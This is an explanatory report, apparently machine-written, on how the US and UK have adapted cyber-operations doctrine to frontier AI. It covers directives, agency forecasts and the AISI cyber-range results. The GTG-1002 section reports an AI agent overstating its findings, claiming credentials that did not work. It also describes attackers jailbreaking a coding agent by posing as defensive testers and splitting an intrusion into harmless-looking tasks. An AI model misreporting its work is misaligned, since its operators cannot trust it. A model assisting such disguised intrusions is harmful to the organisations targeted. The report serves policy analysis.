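# Government doctrine on AI-enabled cyber operations

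## What is cyber doctrine, and what did it say before frontier models?

Government doctrine on AI-enabled cyber operations is the set of stated or demonstrated rules by which states use artificial intelligence to break into computer networks, spy through them, disrupt them and defend them. It covers what a state's forces and agencies do, who authorises it and within what limits. States had rules for cyber operations well before they had frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2025, and faster since April 2026, governments have been revising these rules in strategies, directives, budgets and speeches. The American position they inherited dates from 2018 and the British one from 2023, and both were based on the assumption that skilled people would carry out the operations.

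### Flaws, access and what access is for

Suppose a company sells a device that office staff use to log in to their network from home, and a mistake in its software lets a stranger skip the password check. While the company does not know about this flaw, no fix exists, and the flaw is called a zero-day. The code or procedure someone uses to get in through the flaw is an exploit. Once the company learns of the flaw, it can write a fix, called a patch, which protects only the customers who install it.

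Cyber doctrine classifies an operation by what the intruder does after getting in. The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a top-secret Obama-era directive usually cited as PPD-20, set out the main categories. Network defence takes place on a network with its owner's consent. Cyber collection, the directive's term for espionage, means entering without permission to gather intelligence, with the intent to stay unnoticed. A "cyber effect" is the manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or destruction of a system or the information on it, and an offensive operation aims to cause one in somebody else's network. A defensive effects operation causes the same kinds of effect outside US government networks, but to stop an imminent threor ongoing attack. "Defence" in a military document may therefore include disabling an attacker's machines abroad. In August 2026 President Trump signed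 a memorandum that lets vetted private companies operate against foreign criminal groups. Its definitions of "surveillance" and "effects" operations, as Mondaq's *License To Hack?* (2026) reports them, match PPD-20's almost word for word.

The categories describe purposes, and the same access can serve all of them. An intruder who got in through the login device can copy the office's mail for months or wipe its servers in an afternoon. If the office belongs to a hacking group, the intruder can also learn whom the group plans to attack next, and the intruder's government can warn those people. An owner who discovers the intrusion may be unable to tell which purpose the intruder had. PPD-20 allowed for this overlap by including information useful for "future operations" under collection. Knowledge of the flaw can also serve different purposes. If an agency reports the flaw to the device's maker,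 it protects everyone who owns the device but loses its own way in. The US government decides whether to report such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

### What outsiders can know of secret rules

Statutes are the firmest evidence of doctrine because they are public and binding, but they only show what a government may do. Ney (2020), in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, explained the effect of the US defence act passed in August 2018 while he was general counsel of the Department of Defense. Under the act, secret military activity in cyberspace generally counts as "traditional military activity", which exempts it from the approval and oversight rules for covert action, though the military must still report to Congress. The *Letter to Joseph R. Biden, President of the United States*, from the co-chairs of the Cyberspace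 Solarium Commission, cites section 1642 of the act, which specifically authorizes "active defense" against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The act makes such operations lawful under American law, but it doesn't show how many there are or who approves them.

That second kind of information is in presidential directives, which governments often withhold or publish only in part. The August 2026 memorandum on private companies came with a fact sheet and a classified annex, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), so the public text contains only part of the rules. National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which has governed US military cyber operations since 2018, was still classified in June 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Are DOD’s rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?*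 (2025). Congress waited more than 17 months to see it, as Representative Jim Langevin complained in MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*.

Official summaries are a poor substitute for the text. After nearly five years of litigation, the privacy group EPIC obtained an earlier directive, NSPD-54 of January 2008, in June 2014. EPIC reports in *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity* that the directive differed significantly from the description that had been public until then.

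A leak can make the full operative text of a directive public. PPD-20 was not due to be declassified until October 2037, but Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked it in 2013. The first Trump administration repealed the Obama-era approval rules in 2018, so PPD-20 now shows only what the rules used to be and, by comparison, roughly what changed.

Strategies and military publications are easier to come by. *Ten Years In*, a retrospective on the first decade of US Cyber Command, the military command for cyber operations, lists a Pentagon cyber strategy, the command's own "vision" and a revised manual on cyberspace operations, Joint Publication 3-12, as the results of that decade's thinking. Such documents show how forces mean to organise and what they regard as success. But they are also written with adversaries and legislators in mind, and an ambition in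 a strategy is weak evidence of a capability. Budgets are better evidence, because a government seldom pays for years for something it does not want, though spending does not prove that anyone has used the result. In April 2026, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, put the funds under the command's control at nearly $4 billion, a total that does not separate attack from defence (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*).

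Speeches and testimony come last, and outsiders rely on them more than is comfortable. In his 2020 speech Ney said that NSPM-13 allows the President to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for "time-sensitive" military operations. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, focused on the word "time-sensitive". The public already knew that the delegation concerned actions below the use of force, or below a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic impact. If those actions must also be time-sensitive, the Pentagon has somewhat less freedom to act without the President than observers had thought. But Lawfare had only that one adjective to go on, and did not rule out that it was a passing description with no legal weight.

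### Persistent engagement and NSPM-13

Under PPD-20, any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences" needed the President's specific approval. The term was defined broadly to include loss of life, significant property damage, serious economic impact, serious harm to foreign policy and significant retaliation against the United States. Agencies also had to obtain consent from countries where they expected effects, except in cases of approved military action, self-defence or presidential exemption. DefenseScoop reports that officials at the time treated offensive cyber operations like nuclear weapons when it came to presidential approval, and the military carried out very few such cyber operations before 2018.

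In 2018, U.S. Cyber Command's *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority* set out the doctrine of persistent engagement, which calls for continuous action against adversaries in and near their own networks. It argues that rival states are always in contact because their networks are interconnected, so a force that acts only occasionally gives the advantage to those that act continuously. General Paul Nakasone, who then led the command, held that a force defending inside its own networks has already lost the initiative. He argued that it should instead contest adversaries wherever they operate and keep them uncertain, which the Pentagon's strategy calls "defending forward".

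In practice this covers very different operations. At the mild end are "hunt forward" missions, in which US teams search a partner country's networks for intruders, with its cooperation. Rudd counted more than two dozen in 2025, and they often end with the release of malware samples for security researchers to study. At the other end, Ney described a 2017 operation in Iraq in which US forces disrupted communications at an enemy's main command post. The enemy moved to previously unknown backup sites, exposing its command network to physical strikes.

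NSPM-13 allowed the speed that the doctrine called for by letting the President delegate decisions to the Secretary of Defense within set limits. In a 2021 paper quoted by DefenseScoop, Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's senior lawyer, stressed a less obvious change: the official who holds the delegated power also runs the coordination with other agencies, which the National Security Council used to run. Other departments can still object, but Corn considers a process badly designed if it lets them block a decision without being accountable for the result.

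Supporters of the change can cite the number of operations. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting commander, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that NSPM-13 had increased the ability to carry out operations tenfold. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) gives a later total from Rudd. Neither number is strong evidence, because a tenfold rise on "very few" may still be modest, and some of the 8,000 missions may have been defensive. Langevin's reaction is perhaps more persuasive. He had pressed for access to the memorandum, and after reading it he said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place. The co-chairs of the Solarium Commission later urged President Biden to keep the policy when, according to DefenseScoop's sources, some officials were trying to roll it back.

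The main objection is that constant action in other states' networks invites escalation. Jason Healey's *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace* raised it early. Healey, a former Air Force intelligence officer and White House official, accepted the command vision's diagnosis of cyber conflict and thought its operating model appropriate, but he feared a war with no natural end. Two official texts support the objection. PPD-20 warned that even subtle operations may produce effects in places other than the target. Ney reminded the Pentagon's own lawyers that a state affected by an operation may disagree with Washington about whether the operation amounted to a use of force. If they disagree, an operation that its planners regard as safely below that threshold can still bring a forceful response.

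There is little public evidence on whether the doctrine has worked, and what exists is not very favorable. In June 2025 Representative Don Bacon, who chairs the House subcommittee for military cyber operations and wants a more aggressive posture, said that China "is no longer deterred in the cyber domain". He blamed rules of engagement that he considered still too tight. But persistent engagement had been in place for seven years by then, so a critic who doubts that more operations lead adversaries to show more restraint could cite the same statement.

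### The British statement of 2023

The National Cyber Force is responsible for Britain's offensive cyber operations. The government created it in 2020 with staff from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the foreign intelligence service SIS, and the Ministry of Defence, including the ministry's science laboratory. RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force’s ‘Responsible Cyber Power in Practice’* notes that the force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) was the first public account of the principles behind British cyber operations. The three principles are that operations are accountable, precise in timing and targeting, and calibrated. Accountable operations follow domestic and international law and national values. To calibrate an operation, planners assess its likely impact, including the chance of escalation, and keep reassessing it as conditions change.

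The force also described what it is trying to achieve, which it calls the "doctrine of cognitive effect". Knocking out an adversary's system may gain little, since the adversary can sometimes replace it quickly. Making the system unreliable over a long period can do more, because people stop trusting their data and equipment. The force generally does not admit to its operations, because ambiguity helps. Lawfare noted that the British combine many such operations into campaigns, alongside tools like economic sanctions, for longer-term effect. In that respect the British approach is close to persistent engagement, and the force says that it operates daily. The two approaches differ mainly in emphasis, with the American texts of 2018 stressing initiative and speed and the British text stressing control.

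Some of that control is public. Operations need warrants and authorisations under named statutes, the foreign and defence secretaries are jointly accountable, and a commissioner, a tribunal and a parliamentary committee have oversight roles. But the force says most of the framework "must remain secret", so outsiders cannot see how the three principles are applied in hard cases or check whether ministers have ever turned down a proposal because it was not precise enough. The force also found little evidence that cyber operations are a main contributor to deterrence, and admitted that the effect of covert operations on an adversary's aims is often very hard to measure.

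### What AI puts under pressure

Both doctrines developed during a shortage of skilled people. Experts told DefenseScoop that the main restriction on US operations was lack of authority before 2018 and lack of trained personnel afterwards. In April 2026 Rudd still described his forces as "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment", although they met readiness standards. The Pentagon had not fully foreseen the need for sustained operations at scale when it set up the command in 2010 and authorised its teams in 2012. Rudd's remedy was a new recruitment and training system that would make up for numbers with quality. The British force also reported that many of the skills it needs are scarce at home and abroad. Software that does part of a skilled operator's work would ease the shortage for both forces and for their rivals. It would also weaken an unwritten restraint, because a force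 with few operators has to be selective about its targets.

Preparation is also slow. PPD-20 cautioned that offensive capabilities may take "considerable time and effort" to develop where access and tools for a specific target do not yet exist. The National Cyber Force deals with this by building and adapting reusable capabilities, and by scouting the target's systems before and during an operation. Tom Wingfield, a former Pentagon cyber policy official, told DefenseScoop that three problems drive most of the oversight: knowing what to hit, having a weapon or an access that can reach it, and keeping the damage from spreading. AI that finds flaws or maps networks faster would help with the first two. Whether it would also help contain the damage, on which escalation depends, is a separate question.

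Human approval also takes time. Before a US operation, Ney's lawyers ask what the objective is, where the target is, what the system is used for, how the operators will get in, what effects will follow and which civilians might be affected. The British process has several approval stages covering feasibility, plan, benefits and risks. A former military cyber official told DefenseScoop that when Cyber Command needs to consult other agencies at night or on a weekend, when most civilian staff are away, it can either break the framework or wait. Katie Sutton, then the nominee for the Pentagon's top cyber policy post, told senators in May 2025 that the 2018 authorities needed re-evaluation, partly because of the speed of attacks and the impact of AI. Wingfield suggested that AI could give superiors a clearer view of operations, with limits built in, in place of "clunky 20th century techniques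 for reporting and waiting for permission".

AI agents create a difficulty beyond speed. An agent is a model connected to software tools that takes many steps towards a goal without a human directing each one. Someone who approves its mission approves a goal and some boundaries, but cannot review its actions in advance because no list of them exists yet. This makes the British requirement that capabilities be predictable and controllable much harder to meet, and Ney's questions about access and effects may have no fixed answer when the lawyers ask them.

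The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's national security systems, as Rudd explained in *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA* before his confirmation. Its director also commands Cyber Command, which conducts military attacks, so one officer is responsible for espionage, offence and a large part of defence. The Pentagon once ran separate organisations for defending its networks and for attacking others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Rudd defends the joint post because it lets him decide "at the speed of war", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* reports his warning about the risks of a split.

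The argument for keeping the offensive and defensive missions together is that people who break into networks know best how to protect them. But the missions conflict over every unpatched flaw, which defenders want fixed and operators may want left open. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026) reports that a June 2026 memorandum expanded the NSA's defensive role by widening its authority over the security of those systems. Britain has a similar overlap. GCHQ supplies staff and intelligence to the National Cyber Force and is also the parent of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the public on defence. The more flaws AI models can find, the more often agencies with both missions will have to choose between fixing a flaw and exploiting it.

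## What do security agencies say AI can do in cyber operations, and what have their tests shown?

How much governments need to revise their older doctrine depends on what AI models can do. Intelligence agencies publish judgements about these capabilities and state how likely they are, but seldom cite sources. Government laboratories publish test results and explain their methods, though they run the tests on artificial networks. Britain publishes both judgements and test results, so readers can check one against the other.

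### How the agencies' wording changed

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of GCHQ, judged that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and impact" of cyber attacks over the next two years. Its announcement of the report led with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

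British intelligence assessments use a common scale for expressing probability. "Almost certain" means about 95 percent or more, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent, "likely" 55 to 75, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, and "unlikely" 25 to 35. Because the terms stay fixed, readers can compare assessments from different years.

In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to scout victims, look for flaws, trick people into granting access, write basic malware and sort stolen data. The NCSC expected the most significant change to come from AI-assisted research into flaws and exploits, and thought it highly likely that AI would help the most skilled groups find and use zero-days. It said only highly capable states would get the full benefit in the near term, because they have the money, training data and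 experts. The NCSC listed classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources as its evidence, but did not tie any of them to a particular judgement.

In that assessment, the agency considered "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay in the loop. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between one in four and one in three. The agency also warned that technical surprise was likely.

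By spring 2026 British officials were describing AI's effect on cyber operations as already under way. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that on 30 March the NCSC still saw a short-term advantage for defenders, because attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Eight days later the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. At the NCSC's CYBERUK conference in April, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that frontier AI "is rapidly enabling discovery and exploitation of existing vulnerabilities at scale" (quoted in ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously*). He attached no probability to this claim, and as evidence he pointed to what his audience had "seen in the media in recent days". In May GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, spoke of a "narrowing window"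 for Britain and its allies to stay ahead of countries such as China, SecurityWeek reported.

Horne used the yardstick again in a lecture in June. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as saying that by 2028 it is "highly likely" that attackers will use AI against known vulnerabilities in old technology in critical national infrastructure. RUSI, which hosted the lecture, uses "likely" in its own summary, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, and that is a much weaker claim on the yardstick. ITPro's wording is the better guide because it is a direct quotation.

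The NCSC's formal forecast had changed less than its speeches. In 2025 the agency had already judged it almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws. Horne's forecast for 2028 also concerned known flaws, which usually have a fix, and not zero-days or fully automated attacks. He did not think that attackers would necessarily gain in the long run. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, he argued that AI bug-finding could prove positive if software suppliers used it. In July, when the NCSC set out a plan for AI-driven national defence, it warned that frontier AI could shift the balance in favour of attackers, as FutureScot reported.

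American intelligence agencies used more restrained language, at least in writing. In its *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that AI has the "potential" to "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations", in a list that also covered weapons design and uncrewed vehicles. The chapter on cyber threats names China as the most active and persistent threat to American networks and does not mention AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called AI a major subtheme, which is fair for the report as a whole but not for its treatment of hacking.

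Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, went further when she presented the assessment to senators on 18 March. She said in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) that AI "will likely accelerate these threats" and that both attackers and defenders would use it to gain speed and effectiveness. In American intelligence writing, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. Her one example was a data-extortion operation of August 2025, in which hackers used an AI tool against government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. Both the written assessment and her testimony came about three weeks before Mythos Preview, so their caution is weak evidence of how American analysts judged the models that followed.

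The strongest wording came in a joint statement from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies told business leaders that frontier models would probably outpace industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They used no probability terms and cited no evidence, and CyberScoop noted that they did not invoke secret sources either. CyberScoop took the sentence to mean that advanced AI hacking tools would be broadly available to the public within the year, but *The AI shift in cyber risk* gives no date and does not specify which capability will arrive or who will have it.

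*The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, says that frontier models can find flaws, which attackers can then exploit faster and on a larger scale than before, and that the threat will change as the models improve. It also encourages defenders to look for ways AI could help them. The joint statement, which the agency signed two months later, is more urgent. This may reflect new evidence or simply a different purpose, since the statement is an appeal to company boards to replace old systems and install fixes faster.

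David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, also signed the joint statement. By September the American agencies were also treating the models as something to protect. NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) lists a joint advisory in which the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cyber agency CISA accuse Chinese companies of industrial-scale "distillation", or training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

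### A simulated break-in with 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, tests frontier models and works with the NCSC, which turns the findings into advice. Its simplest cyber tests are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the AISI's review of trends, models in 2023 could do exercises suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete some that call for ten years or more. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

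Each exercise tests one skill, but a real intrusion links dozens of actions across many machines. AISI built "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attack and defence), to test the whole sequence. It represents a company's internal network, and the test begins after the attacker has got in.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the test, in which a model acting as an agent tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model reasons about what to do, issues a command, reads the result and decides on the next command. It has Kali Linux (a standard collection of security-testing programs) and some additional specialised tools. To reach the data, it has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords or other credentials, move between machines, reverse-engineer unfamiliar software and gain further access.

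The designers divided this path into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and the score depends on how far the agent gets. A run is complete only when the agent has passed all 32 steps, which AISI calls full network takeover. Each run may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Software condenses earlier parts of the record so that the agent can keep working beyond the limits of its memory. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the path.

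In the first round, reported in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The runner-up, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed it. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result showed little about how well it would handle industrial equipment.

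AISI then received a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. If a model's true success rate were 45 percent, two batches of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 between versions is weak evidence of improvement on its own. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, is further evidence. Both versions were called "Mythos Preview", which creates a practical difficulty for governments because an assessment of the model written in April no longer described the best version by the time AISI published again.

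From the first round, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. By August, *Sovereign by necessity?* was arguing that this ability was no longer confined to a few closed models.

### How AISI calculates its doubling times

AISI's other widely quoted result is a rate of progress, based on models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI calculates time horizons from a set of narrower exercises because two ranges are too few to show a trend.

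The institute first assigns each exercise a duration. It timed human experts on a little over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the others. Models then attempt every exercise with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. They tend to fail more often as the exercises get longer, and from the success rates AISI estimates the length at which a given model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, that length is 16 minutes. Finally the institute takes the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

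H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering.

The gap between these doubling times matters for planning. Over two years, the period the NCSC's first assessment covered, the horizon becomes 8 times as long if it doubles every 8 months, and about 34 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. This gives some support to the Five Eyes statement's claim that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months, but it doesn't show when any particular capability will arrive.

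The estimate is fragile, mostly for reasons AISI points out. The curve is based on a small number of models, although the February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. Only six exercises last eight hours or more, and the longest lasts twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the token limit. The upper margins on the horizons of these two models, the newest tested, are very wide because the exercises were not hard enough to find their limits.

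Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit makes results comparable over time, but they understate what a well-funded operator could achieve. Both models scored well above the February trend, and AISI declined to say whether they mark a new, faster trend. Some outside support comes from METR, an American non-profit that measures horizons on software engineering tasks. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results.

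### What an undefended network leaves out

"The Last Ones" has no defenders watching it and lacks much of the security software a real company would run. Setting off an alarm carries no penalty for a model. The network is small, and the attacker starts inside it. Since AISI has only two ranges, success on them is also weak evidence that a model would succeed against real targets, which differ in age, layout, equipment and the habits of the people who run them.

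The lack of alarms in AISI's tests matters more for espionage than for destructive attacks. American doctrine has defined cyber espionage partly by the intent to stay unnoticed, and a spy who trips an alarm on the third step has usually failed, even if the remaining 29 steps would have worked. An attacker who only wants to wipe a company's servers may not mind being detected if they finish before anyone responds. AISI's results are therefore better evidence about fast, destructive attacks on weak targets than about the patient collection that takes up much of an intelligence service's effort.

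Tests that include some defences give similar results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested frontier systems on several ranges whose machines ran security software. The systems exploited real flaws in web applications, made progress inside company-like networks, found flaws that the designers had not planted, and altered their attack code to evade the defences. They also missed less obvious ways in, varied widely between runs, lost track during long sequences after the first break-in, and left warning signs behind. The researchers concluded that the systems were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". The findings are consistent with the NCSC's observation in March that model-run attacks are noisy. They are harder to reconcile with Mythos Preview's completed runs, though different models, defences or token budgets could explain that.

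AISI acknowledged that its tests, which had no defenders, could not show whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. It added that the tests also understate the model's ability, because performance was still rising when the runs reached 100 million tokens. Many real organisations have unpatched machines and nobody watching at night, so a test without defenders is less unrealistic for them. AISI is now building test ranges with live monitoring, software that detects intruders on individual machines, and staff or systems that respond during the attack. It also plans to track how AI performs against real systems.

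Some evidence already comes from defensive work on real systems. Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said models were finding flaws in British government systems that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, an account of trials by a joint unit of the NCSC and the science ministry, calls Mythos and GPT-5.5 a "step-change" in cyber capabilities. Nobody planted the flaws in these systems as a puzzle, so such work removes one doubt about results from cyber ranges. But the testers had permission and no reason to hide, so it doesn't show whether models can avoid detection.

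The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American models on cyber and software engineering, among other subjects. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the cyber and software engineering tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Unlike AISI, CAISI was testing which country's models were ahead, and a lead on separate exercises does not show that either country's models could carry out a complete intrusion.

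Developers also rate their own models, and these ratings can go further than anything governments have published. In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in the company's safety framework. Under the framework's April 2025 edition, a model qualifies if it can either find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. AISI's first ranges did not include such well-protected targets. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, made to decide on safeguards, and a cautious company might apply it before the proof is complete.

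### GTG-1002: one reported case of state use

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had detected two months earlier. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

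*Sovereign by necessity?* describes an operation that used a commercial coding agent rather than a model built for hacking. The operators built a framework to direct the agent and falsely presented the work to it as defensive security testing. The framework split the intrusion into small technical jobs that each looked harmless alone. Anthropic reported that the agent scouted networks, tested flaws, collected credentials and sorted stolen data by its likely value.

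Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People made decisions at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided what data to steal.

The percentage measures share of activity, so an agent that sends thousands of requests will account for most of it however important the human decisions are. In GTG-1002, people still decided whom to target and how far to take an intrusion, and those decisions matter most to doctrine. The agent worked under their direction at high speed. This fits the NCSC's May 2025 forecast that skilled people would have to remain in the loop.

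Outside researchers also criticized Anthropic for releasing none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or file signatures, that security companies normally share so that others can look for the same intruder and check the attribution. Critics pointed out that the group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, which skilled operators had been automating for years, and some suspected the company of advertising its product. Anthropic itself reported that the agent overstated its findings, sometimes claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

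In testimony four months later, Gabbard cited the August extortion case as her example of AI in cyber operations and did not mention GTG-1002. She gave no reason, and the omission does not show that American intelligence doubted Anthropic's report. But the best-known account of a state using an AI agent for espionage still rests mainly on the word of Anthropic, whose product the spies used.

The group also used 2025 models, before Mythos Preview completed AISI's range. By August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their own agents had broken into real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. A state that repeated the campaign with newer models might need to check the agent's results less often. Whether it would also let the agent choose targets and start each stage without approval depends more on policy than on capability.

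## What do United States directives tell agencies to do?

Between October 2024 and June 2026, the White House issued four documents that deal directly with AI in cyber operations. President Biden signed a memorandum to the national security agencies, and President Trump later issued a strategy, an executive order and a memorandum. The order and the memoranda assign specific tasks to named officials, often with deadlines, while the strategy only states intentions. Most of the public instructions are about testing models, protecting networks and getting AI to government staff quickly. Very little in them concerns attack, and each memorandum provides for a classified annex.

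### NSM-25: offensive capability as a risk to measure

Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. The memorandum treats offensive cyber operations mainly as something others might carry out with American models. In it, Biden ordered two sets of tests to find out how much the models would help them.

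The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, handled unclassified testing. It had 180 days to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models, and had to check, among other things, whether they could aid offensive cyber operations. The NSA had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how much models, if misused, could speed up such operations. Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If a model looked capable of seriously harming the public, the institute would tell the developer and recommend fixes, but it could not stop a release.

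Agencies, not the institute, decided whether a model was fit for a government mission. They did so under a companion framework, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) reproduces. The framework banned some uses, such as removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It did not ban AI-run attack software, but it presumed malicious software to be "high impact" if it let AI, without human oversight, spread by itself, damage or disrupt critical infrastructure, or rewrite code in ways that risk unintended behaviour.

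To use a high-impact system, an agency had to write a risk assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and make specific people accountable for its actions. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. Senior leaders had to approve uses that could significantly affect international norms. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the requirement would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to the President's national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the total number every year.

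So an American agency could have released a self-spreading AI program against a foreign network if it completed the required paperwork or obtained a waiver. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people approved the main steps and an AI agent did most of the work in between. An American operation run this way might not have counted as running "without human oversight", and so might have fallen outside the presumption. The framework's broader definition of high-impact AI could still have covered it, since that definition included actions posing significant risks to national security or international norms.

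CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes NSM-25, at nearly 40 pages, as by far the most comprehensive policy statement of its kind up to then. R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a strategy for using AI while prioritizing safety and security. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) reports that the Trump White House later claimed the memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption". There was little experience to support either view, because agencies had 180 days to start following the high-impact rules, until late April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

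### The March 2026 strategy

Trump released his cyber strategy on 6 March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) lists the strategy's six "pillars": shaping adversaries' behaviour, streamlining regulation, modernising federal networks, securing critical infrastructure, promoting innovation in AI and other technology, and building the cyber workforce.

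*Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026), a news story reposted on a blog, quotes the strategy's promise to "deploy the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations". The strategy aims to wear down adversaries' capabilities and increase the consequences they face for aggression. Neither the strategy nor the order on cybercrime that Trump signed with it mentions China or Russia directly. Bloomberg Government also reports that the administration wanted to give private companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks. Trump's August memorandum on vetted companies, which covers operations against foreign criminal groups, partly advanced that goal.

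The wording on AI agents is harder to interpret. Mayer Brown (2026) says the strategy prioritises "agentic AI and cyber tools to autonomously detect and disrupt foreign threats". This is the law firm's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of the strategy's exact wording. "Disrupt" could mean either expelling an intruder from a federal network or disabling the intruder's server abroad. Mayer Brown places the sentence next to commitments to secure AI data centres and models, which suggests defence, but another part of the strategy promises offensive operations, so "disrupt" could also include those.

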